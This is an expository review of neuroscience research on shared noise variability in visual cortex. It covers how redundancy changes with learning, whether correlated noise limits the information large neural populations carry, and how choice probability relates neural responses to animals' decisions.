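A grid of 96 electrodes recorded about 34 units per session in monkey R and 83 in monkey G. A unit is either a single neuron or a few neurons that the electrode could not separate. Liu and colleagues defined redundancy as in the table above, as the linear Fisher information after trial shuffling minus the information in the real responses. They corrected both information estimates for the limited number of trials and used the same number of units for every session in an epoch. They also calculated a learning index, which was high when the monkey relied strongly on the stimulus to choose and used it in the ideal way.

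Redundancy started near zero in all four epochs and was significantly higher in late sessions than in early ones. The next table shows how each measure correlated with the learning index across sessions.

| Epoch | Units used | Redundancy | Shuffled information | Real information | Redundancy in passive viewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, cardinal | 17 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| R, oblique | 18 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
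| G, oblique | 44 | 0.61 | 0.34 | −0.15 (not significant) | 0.06 |
| G, cardinal | 55 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.02 |

The shuffled information is the sum of what the single units carry, so its rise means the average unit became more informative. The real information also rose in three epochs, but more slowly. Sharing predicts this pattern for a small sample of neurons. If learning had only added harmful noise, the real information would have fallen.

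Liu and colleagues found that the redundant share of the shuffled information rose from about zero to 50%. Greater neural sensitivity alone would not explain this rise. If every tuning curve became twice as steep and the variability stayed the same, the real and shuffled information would both quadruple. Redundancy, the difference between them, would also quadruple, so its share of the shuffled information would not change. The shared variability must therefore have changed relative to the signal direction.

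After each session, the monkeys usually viewed the patterns passively, without having to judge them. In passive viewing, redundancy did not consistently rise with learning. Late in training, it was higher during the task than in passive viewing in three of the four epochs. Both recordings came from the same units on the same day, so a permanent change in the connections from the eye to V4 is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The exception was monkey R's oblique epoch, in which redundancy rose with learning in passive viewing too and did not differ significantly between the two conditions late in training.

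Neurons should also share more information as evidence accumulates within a trial. Late in training, redundancy rose over the 1.6 seconds in three epochs but not in monkey R's cardinal epoch, where it was already high in the first 200 milliseconds. Liu and colleagues then divided the trials more finely and found a rise there within the first 450 milliseconds. They chose this analysis after seeing the first result, so it is weaker evidence than the results from the other three epochs. The real information grew less within trials than their model predicted and sometimes fell, perhaps because neurons respond less to a stimulus that stays on.

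Monkey G's oblique epoch fits the theory least well. The monkey mostly reported whether one diagonal was present instead of comparing the two, and the real information did not rise with learning. Both monkeys had practised their first task before surgeons implanted the electrodes, so only each monkey's second epoch shows a task that was new when recordings began.

Liu and colleagues controlled for ten measures of gaze and pupil size, one at a time, and the link between redundancy and learning remained in every epoch. They also controlled for several principal components of these measures at once. In three epochs, the link remained significant even when the components covered over 90% of the variation in the measures, but in monkey G's cardinal epoch it remained significant only up to 59%.

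### Fewer correlations or more redundancy

Several earlier studies found that attention and learning reduce noise correlations. Cohen and Maunsell, for example, found this for attention in V4, and Liu and colleagues cite a later study in which the average correlation in visual cortex fell as monkeys learned a task. Many neuroscientists concluded that attention and learning improve performance by reducing these correlations.

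Most of these studies measured the average correlation over all pairs of neurons, which can fall while redundancy rises. Suppose two neurons prefer horizontal patterns and two prefer vertical ones. If a varying belief raises the correlation by 0.1 in the two pairs that share a preference and lowers it by 0.1 in the four pairs with opposite preferences, the average falls by (0.4 − 0.2)/6, or about 0.03. In Liu and colleagues' recordings, the average correlation fell in one epoch, rose in another and did not change significantly in the other two.

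This does not fully explain the results for attention, because Cohen and Maunsell also estimated that the lower correlations made the population more sensitive. Lange and Haefner suggest that attention makes inference more accurate, so beliefs vary less and add less shared variability. But the theory then allows shared variability along f′ to rise when an animal learns a task and fall when it pays closer attention, so a fall would count against the theory only if researchers could measure how much the animal's beliefs varied.

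Single neurons often do about as well as the whole animal. Zohary and colleagues attribute this to noise that pooling cannot remove. Liu and colleagues also propose that after training, a single neuron does well partly because it contains information from many others. The two explanations are compatible, since neurons that share information also share its errors.

Liu and colleagues accept that their data fit other explanations of what redundancy is for. Redundancy could let later areas read the answer from almost any group of neurons, help the brain learn faster, or make the inputs to the next neuron more consistent over time. The information could also spread through connections within V4 rather than through feedback from decision areas. They consider feedback the better explanation because redundancy depended on whether the monkey was doing the task, but they did not test this by blocking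 the feedback.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The rise in redundancy cannot show that neurons represent samples, because Lange and Haefner derive it for other probabilistic codes too. An ambiguous stimulus with two clear interpretations would be a better test. If neurons represent samples, activity on a single trial should move between two patterns, one for each interpretation, and spend more time in the more probable one. A varying gain would instead make a single pattern stronger or weaker. Researchers would need to record many neurons and count spikes in windows of tens of milliseconds, because a count over a whole trial would blend the two patterns.

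To distinguish between codes that represent posteriors, Lange and Haefner propose varying the noise in the stimulus. If feedback pushes neurons along f′ at every noise level and in several tasks, the code probably averages responses in the way their proof requires. If the direction changes, the brain may use a different probabilistic code or may have learned the task imperfectly.

Inference is harder to distinguish from feedback that merely favours neurons useful for the task. A monkey's attention might wander between the two orientations, which would also create shared variability along f′. Switching tasks helps show whether shared variability changes with the task. Lange and Haefner cite a study in which monkeys alternated between orientation tasks, and the part of V1's noise correlations specific to each task matched the neurons' sensitivities in that task (r = 0.61). But the monkeys needed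 long retraining between tasks, so slower changes in their visual cortex might have contributed. Lange and Haefner recommend switching the task from trial to trial while recording a large, random sample of neurons, and cooling the areas that send feedback to see whether the pattern disappears.

Even that experiment would not rule out wandering attention, which could switch with the task and depend on the same areas. Changing how often each answer is correct might help. If the feedback carries probabilities, making clockwise trials more common should shift the average response to an ambiguous pattern towards clockwise, and the shift should be larger for more ambiguous patterns. Attention could produce a similar bias, so the size of the shift would matter more than its direction.

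Recording from more V4 neurons would test whether learning redistributes information or adds it. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, small groups of neurons gained information with learning while the full population of 256 lost some. The 17 to 55 units in their main analyses correspond to the small groups, so the total information in V4 could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

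## Does shared variability limit what a population can encode?

Liu and colleagues' samples were too small to show how much information V4 as a whole holds, and Zohary and colleagues' pooling formula sets a limit only for a decoder that takes a plain average. The direction of the variability that neurons share determines whether a decoder that weights them unequally also has a limit. Researchers who have recorded from hundreds or thousands of neurons in mouse V1 have reached opposite conclusions about whether such a limit exists.

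### Linear Fisher information and the best weights

Suppose a decoder has to tell apart two striped patterns that differ slightly in angle. As before, f′ lists the slopes of the neurons' tuning curves. If a linear decoder has weights w, a one-unit change in the stimulus shifts its total by wᵀf′ on average, and over repeats of a single stimulus the total has a variance of wᵀΣw. The decoder's precision is the squared shift divided by the variance,

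(wᵀf′)² / (wᵀΣw).

The weights w = Σ⁻¹f′ maximize this, and the maximum is f′ᵀΣ⁻¹f′, the linear Fisher information. *Measuring Fisher Information Accurately in Correlated Neural Populations* (Kanitscheider, Coen-Cagli and colleagues, 2015) describes it as the inverse of the variance of the best linear estimate of the stimulus. If the stimulus is an angle in degrees, an information of 100 means the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.1°.

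For a single neuron, this measure is the squared slope divided by the variance, as in the earlier example of learning. It excludes any information that a weighted sum cannot extract. For example, V1 neurons carry information about faces, but Kanitscheider and colleagues note that extracting it takes sophisticated non-linear processing, so V1 has little linear information about faces.

The two neurons from the earlier table show how information depends on the direction in which a signal changes their responses. For picture A, each had a variance of 5 and their covariance was 3, so the cloud of responses had a variance of 8 along the diagonal on which both neurons rise together and 2 at right angles to it. Suppose a small change in the picture raises both neurons by one spike. This shifts the cloud along its long axis, so the old and new clouds overlap heavily. The squared length of f′ is 2,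 so the information is 2/8 = 0.25. If the change instead raises one neuron by a spike and lowers the other by a spike, the cloud shifts across its long axis, the two clouds overlap less, and the information is 2/2 = 1. Without the noise correlation, it would be 2/5 = 0.4 in both cases. Doubling every variance and covariance would halve the information, while turning the signal direction by a right angle changes it fourfold. Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke likewise find that whether noise correlations help or harm depends on their fine structure as well as their magnitude.

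A neuron that does not respond to the change can still help decode it. If the change raises neuron 1 by one spike and leaves neuron 2 alone, the information is 1/5 = 0.2 from neuron 1 alone and 5/16, or about 0.31, from the pair. The best weights are in the ratio 5 to −3. The decoder subtracts part of neuron 2's count because that count reveals some of the noise in neuron 1's count.

With many neurons, the cloud has many axes. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, write the information as a sum over them:

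I = Σᵢ |f′|² cos²θᵢ / λᵢ,

where λᵢ is the variance along axis i and θᵢ is the angle between that axis and f′. The values of cos²θᵢ add up to 1, so each is the share of the signal that lies along its axis. An axis with little variance can contribute a lot of information even if only a small part of the signal lies along it.

### Variability that looks like a change in the stimulus

A decoder can cancel shared variability that points away from f′, but not variability along f′ itself. Suppose that on each trial the whole population responds as if the stimulus were s + δ instead of s, where δ is random with variance ε. For small δ, the responses shift by δf′, so the covariance matrix becomes Σ = Σ₀ + εf′f′ᵀ, where Σ₀ is the covariance from all other sources of variability.

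Let I₀ be the information the population would have with Σ₀ alone. The best estimate of the stimulus now has two independent errors, one with variance 1/I₀ and one with variance ε. The information is the inverse of their sum:

I = 1 / (1/I₀ + ε) = I₀ / (1 + εI₀).

I cannot exceed 1/ε, however large I₀ becomes. Reweighting the neurons does not help, because Σ⁻¹f′ equals Σ₀⁻¹f′ divided by 1 + εI₀, so the best weights have the same proportions as under Σ₀.

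Moreno-Bote and colleagues derived this limit in 2014. They called such variability differential correlations and argued that only these can limit information in a large population. According to Moosavi and colleagues, the original proof covered only certain covariance matrices. They prove more generally that if information rises towards a ceiling as a sample from a fixed population grows, the sample's covariance matrix must contain a differential-correlation component.

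Suppose each neuron would add 0.1 units of information without the shared component, so that I₀ = 0.1N, and let ε = 0.01. The ceiling is then 100 units. A hundred neurons carry about 9 units instead of 10, a thousand carry 50 instead of 100, and ten thousand carry about 91 instead of 1,000. Reaching 95% of the ceiling takes 19,000 neurons. Extra neurons never reduce the information, since the decoder can give them a weight of zero.

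This component is very hard to detect in pairs of neurons. If the neurons are otherwise independent and equally informative, it gives each pair a correlation of about 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, positive if their slopes have the same sign and negative if they don't. Typical noise correlations are a hundred times larger. The standard error of a correlation is about 1/√T for T trials, so it would take a million trials to reduce the error for one pair to 0.001. But the covariances add up along f′. With 1,000 neurons, the shared component has as much variance in that direction as one neuron's private noise, and with 10,000 neurons it has ten times as much.

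The limit applies to telling neighbouring stimuli apart. *Strong, but not weak, noise correlations are beneficial for population coding* (2024) also calculates mutual information, which measures how much a response reveals about the stimulus over its whole range. In simulated pairs of neurons tuned to an angle, differential correlations always reduced the Fisher information, but when strong enough they increased the mutual information unless the two neurons had identical tuning. One reason is that f′ points in different directions at different angles, so strong correlations can stretch the clouds of responses to distant angles so that they overlap less.

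### How too few trials distort the estimate

Experimenters have to estimate both f′ and Σ from a limited number of trials, and errors in both bias the estimated information upward. Squaring a noisy estimate of f′ adds the variance of its error to the result. Inverting a noisy estimate of Σ gives too much weight to directions that show too little variance by chance.

Kanitscheider and colleagues worked out both biases for bell-shaped noise. With N neurons and T trials of each of two stimuli that differ by d, the corrected estimate is

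naive estimate × (2T − N − 3)/(2T − 2) − 2N/(Td²).

With 50 neurons and 50 trials of each of two identical pictures, the true information is zero, but the naive calculation would on average imply that a decoder could tell the pictures apart about 85% of the time.

Testing a decoder on held-out trials instead underestimates the information in the population, because a decoder fitted to few trials has poor weights. In Kanitscheider and colleagues' simulations of 50 neurons, this method needed about 25 times as many trials as neurons to reach 90% of the true information. The corrected formula did as well with 250 trials per stimulus as the decoder did with 1,000, but it can be used only when the number of trials per stimulus is more than about half the number of neurons.

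Both errors grow as an experimenter adds neurons without adding trials. The naive formula can therefore make information seem to rise without limit after it has levelled off, while held-out decoding can suggest a plateau when information is still rising.

### Evidence for a ceiling in mouse visual cortex

In a 2020 study, Rumyantsev and colleagues built a microscope with 16 laser beams to record up to 2,191 neurons at once in the visual cortex of awake mice. Five mice saw moving stripes tilted 30° to one side or the other, between 217 and 332 times each. The researchers compressed each population's activity to the five dimensions that best separated the two patterns, fitted a decoder to half the trials and tested it on the other half. As they added neurons, the information levelled off in the real data but kept growing in the trial-shuffled data. Shared noise limited the information in groups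 of 800 to 1,300 neurons. The result was similar for stripes tilted by only 6°.

The largest shared fluctuation was nearly perpendicular to the signal, so it removed little information. The fluctuations that did limit the information were about ten times smaller and almost undetectable in pairwise correlations. Rumyantsev and colleagues compared about 3.5 million pairs of neurons that preferred the same pattern with a similar number that preferred opposite ones, and found nearly identical distributions of noise correlations.

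In *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021) recorded fewer neurons but repeated each stimulus at least as many times as there were neurons, which let them correct the estimates for bias. Four mice watched faint stripes drift in one of eight directions for half a second at a time. The researchers recorded 273 to 386 neurons in each of the 16 sessions. About a third of these had no appreciable tuning, but the researchers kept them because untuned neurons can help cancel noise.

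If each neuron adds c units of information apart from the limiting component, and the ceiling is I∞, the earlier formula becomes

1/I = 1/(cN) + 1/I∞.

Plotting 1/I against 1/N should then give a straight line that meets the vertical axis at 1/I∞. If information grew in proportion to N forever, the line would pass through the origin. In every session, Kafashan and colleagues found a nearly perfect straight line that met the axis above zero. A model with a ceiling also fitted better than one with linear growth for almost all pairs of directions, though only by a small margin in their example session. After trial shuffling, the linear model fitted better.

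They estimate that tens of thousands of neurons would provide 95% of the information at the ceiling. Mouse V1 has between 283,000 and 655,500 neurons, so its code would be highly redundant. A well-chosen 30% of the recorded neurons provided 90% of the information about one pair of directions but only about 55% for a neighbouring pair, so this redundancy doesn't mean that a few special neurons hold most of the information.

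In another experiment, two mice saw stripes at either 10% or 25% contrast. If the ceiling on information reflects how much the eyes take in, higher contrast should raise it. In four sessions, the recorded neurons carried more information about most pairs of directions at 25% contrast, and the estimated ceiling rose in three of those sessions.

### Thresholds far finer than a mouse's behaviour

Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues (2021), in *High precision coding in visual cortex*, recorded up to 50,000 neurons at once in V1 and neighbouring visual areas. They used linear regression to estimate the angle of a pattern from a weighted sum of the neurons' responses. In V1, they could reliably decode differences as small as 0.35°. They distinguished 45° from 46° on 95% of test trials, although estimates from a single neuron varied widely from one showing to the next.

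Mice in another laboratory's experiment could only tell apart angles that differed by about 29°, more than 80 times the neural threshold. Since the threshold is proportional to 1/√I, the neurons had nearly 7,000 times as much information as that behaviour required. But the ratio depends on which behavioural study is used. Kafashan and colleagues cite mouse thresholds from 6.6° to 40°, with various stimuli, and even the lowest is about 19 times the neural threshold.

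Stringer and colleagues also found that variability in V1 did not explain the variability of the animals' choices in a visual task. Activity related to behaviour arose instead across a network of non-sensory areas. They conclude that a mouse's perception is limited by how later areas decode the signals, not by noise in the visual cortex.

This conclusion is compatible with a limit on the information in V1, provided the limit is high. It is harder to reconcile with Rumyantsev and colleagues' suggestion that the limiting noise they found matches how sharply mice can see. Stringer and colleagues' own extrapolation also gave a finite limit. They fitted their decoding error with a constant plus a term that shrinks as 1/N, and the constant was above zero.

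### Two power laws and unlimited growth

Moosavi and colleagues reanalysed part of these data and found no ceiling. They used recordings of 17,631 to 21,469 V1 neurons in each of five mice that passively watched still patterns at angles between 43° and 47°. They divided the trials into those up to 45° and those above it, with between 1,855 and 2,654 trials per group in each mouse. They then drew random samples of neurons from each population and measured how the terms of the sum over axes changed with sample size.

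In a random sample, the squared length of the signal, |f′|², grows in proportion to N, because each new neuron adds its own squared slope. A ceiling is therefore possible only if the noise also grows in proportion to N along the directions that contain the signal.

A power law describes how the noise variance is spread over the axes. If the axes are ranked from the noisiest down, the variance along the axis of rank i is roughly proportional to

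N × i^−(1+α).

In the example mouse, α was 0.164. The variance along each of the top-ranked axes grows in proportion to N, so these axes could limit the information. But the variance falls steeply with rank, so a large sample has very many axes with little noise.

The share of the signal along each axis, cos²θᵢ, also follows a power law. It is proportional to λᵢ^γ, where λᵢ is the variance along that axis. If γ were 0, the signal would be spread evenly over all the axes. A larger γ puts more of the signal on the noisiest axes. In the example mouse, γ was 1.415.

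Substituting both laws into the sum makes N cancel from each of the leading terms. What remains of the term for rank i is proportional to i^−p, where p = (1 + α)(γ − 1). A larger sample then adds information only by adding more terms. If p is above 1, the terms shrink fast enough for their sum to approach a finite limit. If p is below 1, the sum grows without bound, roughly as N^(1−p). The boundary p = 1 corresponds to a critical exponent of

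γ_c = 1 + 1/(1 + α) = (2 + α)/(1 + α).

For the example mouse, γ_c is 1.859, well above the measured γ of 1.415. Its p is 1.164 × 0.415, or about 0.483, so the information should grow as N^0.517, which is close to the square root of N. Ten times as many neurons would provide about 3.3 times as much information, compared with ten times as much if they varied independently. The other four mice also had a γ below the critical value. On this account, shared variability makes the neurons very redundant without putting an upper bound on the information they can encode.

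These exponents come from estimated covariance matrices, which overestimate the largest variances and underestimate the smallest. To correct for this, Moosavi and colleagues guess the true variances, simulate experiments with the same number of trials, and adjust the guess until the variances measured in the simulations match those measured in the real data. They correct the angles between the signal and the noise axes in a similar way, and then allow for the error in the estimated signal itself.

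After the correction, α averaged 0.10 across mice and γ averaged 1.26, with a critical value of 1.91. Every mouse was still below the critical value. But with these averages, the growth formula gives about N^0.71 instead of N^0.52, so the absence of a ceiling is better supported than any particular growth rate.

### What each study extrapolates

These conclusions about very large populations all depend on extending a curve beyond the data used to fit it. Kafashan and colleagues extended theirs from about 330 neurons to tens of thousands. They compared a model in which information approaches a ceiling with one in which it grows linearly, but information can also grow more slowly than linearly without ever reaching a limit. The table compares two invented formulas. The earlier example, 0.1N/(1 + 0.001N), has a ceiling of 100, while 0.1N/√(1 + N/435) eventually grows as the square root of N.

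| Neurons | Information with a ceiling | Information without a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| 300 | 23.1 | 23.1 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 55 |
| 10,000 | 91 | 204 |
| 100,000 | 99 | 658 |

The two never differ by more than 1% for populations of up to 330 neurons. Moosavi and colleagues make the same objection more generally, arguing that a good fit over a limited range cannot establish a ceiling because I₀ may be any function that keeps growing. Kafashan and colleagues consider it unlikely that information starts to grow linearly again in populations larger than those they recorded, but they accept that only a recording of every neuron could rule this out.

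Rumyantsev and colleagues recorded more neurons, but their method may have missed some of the information. If the variance along an axis grows in proportion to the number of neurons, the information from that axis cannot exceed a fixed amount. The information from five such axes will therefore always level off, even if the axes left out would have kept adding information. When Moosavi and colleagues applied the method to simulated data in which information had no ceiling, the estimated information still leveled off.

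Rumyantsev and colleagues had tested this possibility. Their method correctly found no ceiling in simulated data without one, and a decoder that used all the dimensions of the real data gave the same result as the compressed one. However, their simulated noise was mostly independent between neurons, with at most one strong fluctuation shared by all of them. Moosavi and colleagues instead simulated noise with a wide range of variances. The decoder that used all the dimensions also penalised large weights, which limits its use of directions with little variance, where the best decoder needs its largest weights.

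Those directions matter in real recordings. In Kafashan and colleagues' data, the axes that accounted for 90% of the noise variance contained only about 59% of the information. Capturing 90% of the information required about 87% of all the axes.

Moosavi and colleagues also extrapolate. Each recording included about 20,000 neurons, but they estimated γ in the example mouse from samples of 1,000 to 2,500. Applying the direct formula to 20,000 neurons would require more than 10,000 trials per stimulus. For two stimuli at 1.4 seconds per trial, that is nearly eight hours of continuous viewing. Their result therefore assumes that both power laws hold in populations far larger than the samples used to fit them. It also depends on the directions with the least variance, which are the hardest to measure. In tests on simulated populations, the method distinguished bounded from unbounded growth, but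 they warn that it becomes less reliable when γ is large.

A weak limiting component could also be missed. If ε were 0.0001 in the earlier example, the ceiling would be 10,000, but a sample of 2,500 neurons would have only 2.4% less information than it would without the component. That difference would be very hard to detect in the fitted exponents.

Differences in scanning speed could also explain part of the disagreement about how many neurons it takes to approach the ceiling. Kafashan and colleagues scanned the brain 30 times a second, while Stringer's group scanned it about three times a second when recording about 20,000 neurons. Kafashan and colleagues argue that slower scanning adds noise to each neuron's measured activity, so more neurons are needed. Slower scanning would not create unlimited growth by itself, however.

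### The limit set by the eye

Information in V1 cannot grow without limit. The eye takes in a finite amount of light and has a finite number of cells, so its output contains a finite amount of information about the angle of a pattern. Later processing can lose some of that information or make it easier to extract, but cannot add to it. If the best possible estimate from the eye's output has an error of 0.1°, an estimate from V1 cannot have a smaller error, no matter how many neurons it uses or how their noise is arranged.

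*Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* explains how this limit reaches the cortex. Cortical neurons receive input from a smaller population and inherit its noise along with its signal. An input error that resembles a slightly different angle shifts the cortical neurons' responses together along f′, the limiting component in Moreno-Bote and colleagues' formula. The problem may begin in the eye. *Information Geometry of the Retinal Representation Manifold* finds that noise in a model of the retina is largest in nearly the same direction as the model's most informative signal. Removing the noise correlations made the model's responses easier to tell apart at every population size.

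Moosavi and colleagues accept the limits set by the retina and by the finite number of neurons in V1. Their result about how noise in V1 is arranged would mean that this noise does not lower the limit further. The brain also has to approximate many computations that it cannot carry out exactly. Kafashan and colleagues argue that these approximations could lose more information than noisy sensors do, so they suspect that the eye is not the main limit.

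For a real mouse, the bounded and unbounded accounts may differ less than their names suggest. If 20,000 neurons give a threshold of 0.35° and information grows as N^0.517, then 500,000 neurons, a plausible number for the whole of V1, would have about 5.3 times as much information. The threshold would fall to about 0.15°, unless the eye limits it to a higher value.

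## Does the brain use what an experimenter can decode?

Stringer and colleagues decoded the angle of a pattern from a mouse's visual cortex far more precisely than mice can report it. Much of the information in a neural population may therefore never affect what the animal does. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* (Yang, Walker and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes how neural responses relate to the stimulus from how they relate to behaviour, and notes that a brain could encode a stimulus well but use that information poorly. To find out which information the brain uses, researchers have to compare neural responses with the animal's choices on the same trials, or change the activity and see whether behaviour changes.

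### Choice probability

When a stimulus is hard to judge, an animal gives different answers on different trials. If the readout uses a neuron, the animal should lean towards the answer the neuron supports on trials when the neuron happens to fire more. Britten, Newsome and colleagues (1996) looked for this effect in the motion area MT in *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons*. On each trial, a macaque watched a patch of dots for two seconds. Some dots drifted together in one direction while the rest appeared at random, and the monkey then looked at one of two targets to report the direction. The researchers recorded 299 neurons in four macaques, one neuron at a time, and matched the two possible directions to each neuron's preferred direction and its opposite.

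They called their measure of the effect choice probability. It is the chance that, for a single stimulus, the neuron fired more on a random trial when the monkey chose the neuron's preferred direction than on a random trial when it chose the opposite direction. For example, if the spike counts were 6, 8 and 10 before preferred choices and 5, 7 and 9 before opposite choices, the preferred choice has the higher count in six of the nine possible pairs, which gives a choice probability of 0.67. A value of 0.5 means that the neuron's activity does not predict the choice.

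The average choice probability in MT was about 0.55, and neurons fired about 7% more before preferred choices. Only about a quarter of the neurons had values significantly different from 0.5, but 84% of those were above it. The effect was just as large when the monkeys saw the same dots on every trial, so small differences between stimuli cannot explain it. It disappeared when the dots were outside the part of the visual field the neuron responded to.

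Britten and colleagues concluded that MT neurons probably supply the evidence for the decision. The difference in firing between the two choices appeared within about 50 milliseconds of the start of the response and then stayed constant, whereas they expected feedback from a developing decision to build up gradually. They also inferred that the readout pools many neurons, because each neuron in a very small pool would predict the choice much better than the recorded neurons did.

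### Neurons that predict a choice without causing it

A neuron can have a high choice probability even if the readout doesn't use it. In the earlier pool of 100 neurons with noise correlations of 0.1, the average has a variance of 0.109, and each neuron correlates with the average at √0.109, or 0.33. A neuron outside the pool that has the same noise correlation of 0.1 with every neuron inside it correlates with the average at 0.1/√0.109, or 0.30. If the readout uses the pool's average, and the animal's answer depends only on whether that average is above or below its usual value, the choice probabilities are about 0.65 for a neuron in the pool and 0.64 for the neuron outside it. Without noise correlations, they would be about 0.55 and 0.5.

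Shared variability can therefore make the two kinds of neuron almost impossible to tell apart. *Contribution of correlated noise and selective decoding to choice probability measurements* calls this an extreme case of a wider concern, that choice probabilities may mostly reflect correlated noise. *A micro-pool model for decision-related signals in visual cortical areas* argues that a neuron's choice probability is better evidence of which other neurons it is connected to than of its own role in perception.

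A general change in arousal is a less likely explanation for the MT results. Macke and Nienborg (2019), in *Choice (-history) correlations in sensory cortex*, point out that it would affect neurons with opposite preferences in the same way. If every neuron fired more before the monkey answered "up", choice probabilities would be above 0.5 for neurons that prefer upward motion and below 0.5 for neurons that prefer downward motion, so the average over both groups would be about 0.5.

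Feedback is harder to exclude, because it can raise the activity of exactly those neurons whose preferred stimulus matches the choice. Nienborg and Cumming tested for it in visual area V2 in *Decision-related activity in sensory neurons reflects more than a neuron's causal effect* (2009). Two macaques judged whether a patch of dots was nearer or farther than its surroundings. The patch's depth changed at random 96 times a second, which let the researchers measure how much each moment of the two-second stimulus influenced the monkey's answer.

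The early part of the stimulus influenced the monkeys' answers much more than the later part. If choice probability came only from the neurons' effect on the decision, it should also have fallen over the trial, but it levelled off after about half a second. The effect of reward size does not fit a purely feedforward account either. When a larger reward was available, the monkeys relied more on the stimulus and performed better, so noise in the sensory neurons should have influenced their answers more, yet choice probabilities were smaller. Nienborg and Cumming suggest that the monkeys started each trial with an expectation that changed the neurons' responses, and that this expectation influenced the answer less when the monkeys paid more attention to the evidence.

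In the 76 neurons Nienborg and Cumming recorded, responses to the stimulus were about 16% stronger on average before preferred choices. The increase looked like a change in gain and was larger than they could explain by the effect of noisy neurons on the decision. They accept that a sufficiently elaborate network of correlated neurons, some of them outside the readout, might produce all three results without feedback.

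An expectation of this kind could also explain the early effect in MT. If the monkey expects one direction when the trial begins, feedback could change the neurons' gain starting with their first response to the dots. Britten and colleagues found no difference in firing before the dots appeared, but a change in gain would be hard to see then because there is little activity to multiply. Macke and Nienborg conclude that choice-related activity can be both a cause and a consequence of the decision, and that the consequences are more prominent later in the trial.

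### Working back to the readout's weights

If noise correlations help to determine choice probabilities, measuring the correlations should let us correct for them. The mathematics is simpler for the choice correlation, which is the correlation between a neuron's response and the animal's estimate of the stimulus over repeats of the same stimulus. For small effects, the choice probability is about 0.5 plus 0.45 times the choice correlation, so the average choice probability of 0.55 in MT corresponds to a choice correlation of about 0.11.

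Suppose the readout is a weighted sum of the neurons' responses, with weights w. As *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* derives, the choice correlation of neuron k is

C_k = (Σw)_k / (σ_k √(wᵀΣw)),

where σ_k is the standard deviation of the neuron's response and (Σw)_k is its covariance with the readout's total. The two neurons from the earlier example, with variances of 5 and a covariance of 3, show how far the choice correlations can differ from the weights.

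| Weight of neuron 1 | Weight of neuron 2 | Choice correlation of neuron 1 | Choice correlation of neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 5 | −3 | 0.8 | 0 |

In the first row, the readout ignores neuron 2, but neuron 2 has a choice correlation of 0.6 because it shares noise with neuron 1. The second row has the weights that were best in the earlier example, where the stimulus affects only neuron 1. This readout uses neuron 2 to cancel noise, yet neuron 2 has no choice correlation.

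An experimenter who knows Σ can recover the readout's weights, up to an overall scale, by multiplying each choice correlation by the neuron's standard deviation and then applying Σ⁻¹. In 2013, Haefner and colleagues derived the corresponding relation for choice probabilities in *Inferring decoding strategies from choice probabilities in the presence of correlated variability*, and showed how to infer the weights from measurable quantities.

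The calculation assumes that the recording includes every neuron the readout uses. If the experimenter had recorded only neuron 2 in the first row, the calculation would have given it all the weight, even though the readout ignores it. The same error can occur on a larger scale when the readout uses a brain area that nobody recorded.

Small measurement errors can also distort the estimated weights. Suppose the two neurons had a noise correlation of 0.9 and the readout used only neuron 1. Neuron 2's choice correlation would then be 0.9, but measuring it as 0.95 would give neuron 2 about a third of neuron 1's weight, when it should have none. In large populations, researchers can usually recover only how strongly the readout uses the few largest patterns of shared variability, not the weight of each neuron.

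Researchers can avoid measuring Σ if they only want to know whether the readout is optimal. With the best linear weights, Σ cancels out of the equation and leaves

C_k = d′_k / d′,

where d′_k measures how well neuron k alone distinguishes two stimuli and d′ measures how well the animal does. If a neuron is half as sensitive as the animal, its choice correlation should be 0.5. Yang and colleagues point out that this test needs only recordings of single neurons, which do not have to be simultaneous.

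Yang and colleagues extend the test to information that a weighted sum would miss. For example, a neuron might respond strongly to a white edge on black and weakly to a black edge on white, with the size of the difference depending on the edge's angle. If both kinds of edge are equally common, the neuron's average response can be the same at every angle, but the squared distance of its response from that average still depends on the angle. An optimal readout should use these squared distances, and the animal's choices should correlate with each one in proportion to how informative it is. They found this pattern in V1 of monkeys that judged the orientation of visual patterns, which is consistent with a nearly optimal nonlinear readout.

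But feedback can produce the same pattern. Lange and Haefner show that if an animal's beliefs influence its sensory neurons, the resulting choice probabilities should also grow in proportion to the neurons' sensitivity. A neuron could therefore pass the test for optimal readout without contributing to the decision. *Stimulus-choice (mis)alignment in primate area MT* likewise divides existing models into those in which shared variability limits an optimal readout and those in which feedback from the choice changes the sensory responses.

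### Less information and better choices

Reducing the linear Fisher information in a population does not necessarily make behaviour worse if the brain's actual readout cannot use the best possible weights. Shared variability might even improve behaviour by making the remaining information easier to pass on.

Spike timing is one way this could happen. Many neurons add up their inputs over only 5 to 10 milliseconds, so spikes that arrive together are more likely to make them fire. Suppose two input neurons each fire in 10% of 5-millisecond windows. If they are independent, they fire together in 1% of windows. A correlation of 0.1 raises this to 1.9%, although neither neuron fires more often. A neuron that needed both inputs would respond nearly twice as often.

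Agreement between neurons may matter over longer periods too. Suppose two groups of neurons each favour the correct answer on 75% of trials. If their errors are independent, both groups are right on 56% of trials and both are wrong on 6%. If their errors always coincide, both are right on 75% and both are wrong on 25%. The second group then adds no information, but an animal that responds only when both groups agree would give the correct answer more often. It would also give the wrong answer more often, so the correlation would help only if failing to respond is about as bad for the animal as being wrong.

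Recordings from the mouse posterior parietal cortex, an area involved in decisions and navigation, provide some evidence for this trade-off. The mice used sights or sounds to decide which way to turn in a virtual maze. Noise correlations reduced the information that a decoder could extract from the neurons, but they were higher on correct trials than on error trials. In a statistical model of the mice's choices, the information in the neurons had a larger effect when different neurons, or the same neurons at different times, indicated the same choice. The model predicted that the mice would perform worse without the correlations, even though the neurons would then carry more information.

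The model predicts this benefit, but the experiment did not test it by removing the correlations from a working brain. Attention might also make a mouse's activity more consistent and, separately, improve its choices.

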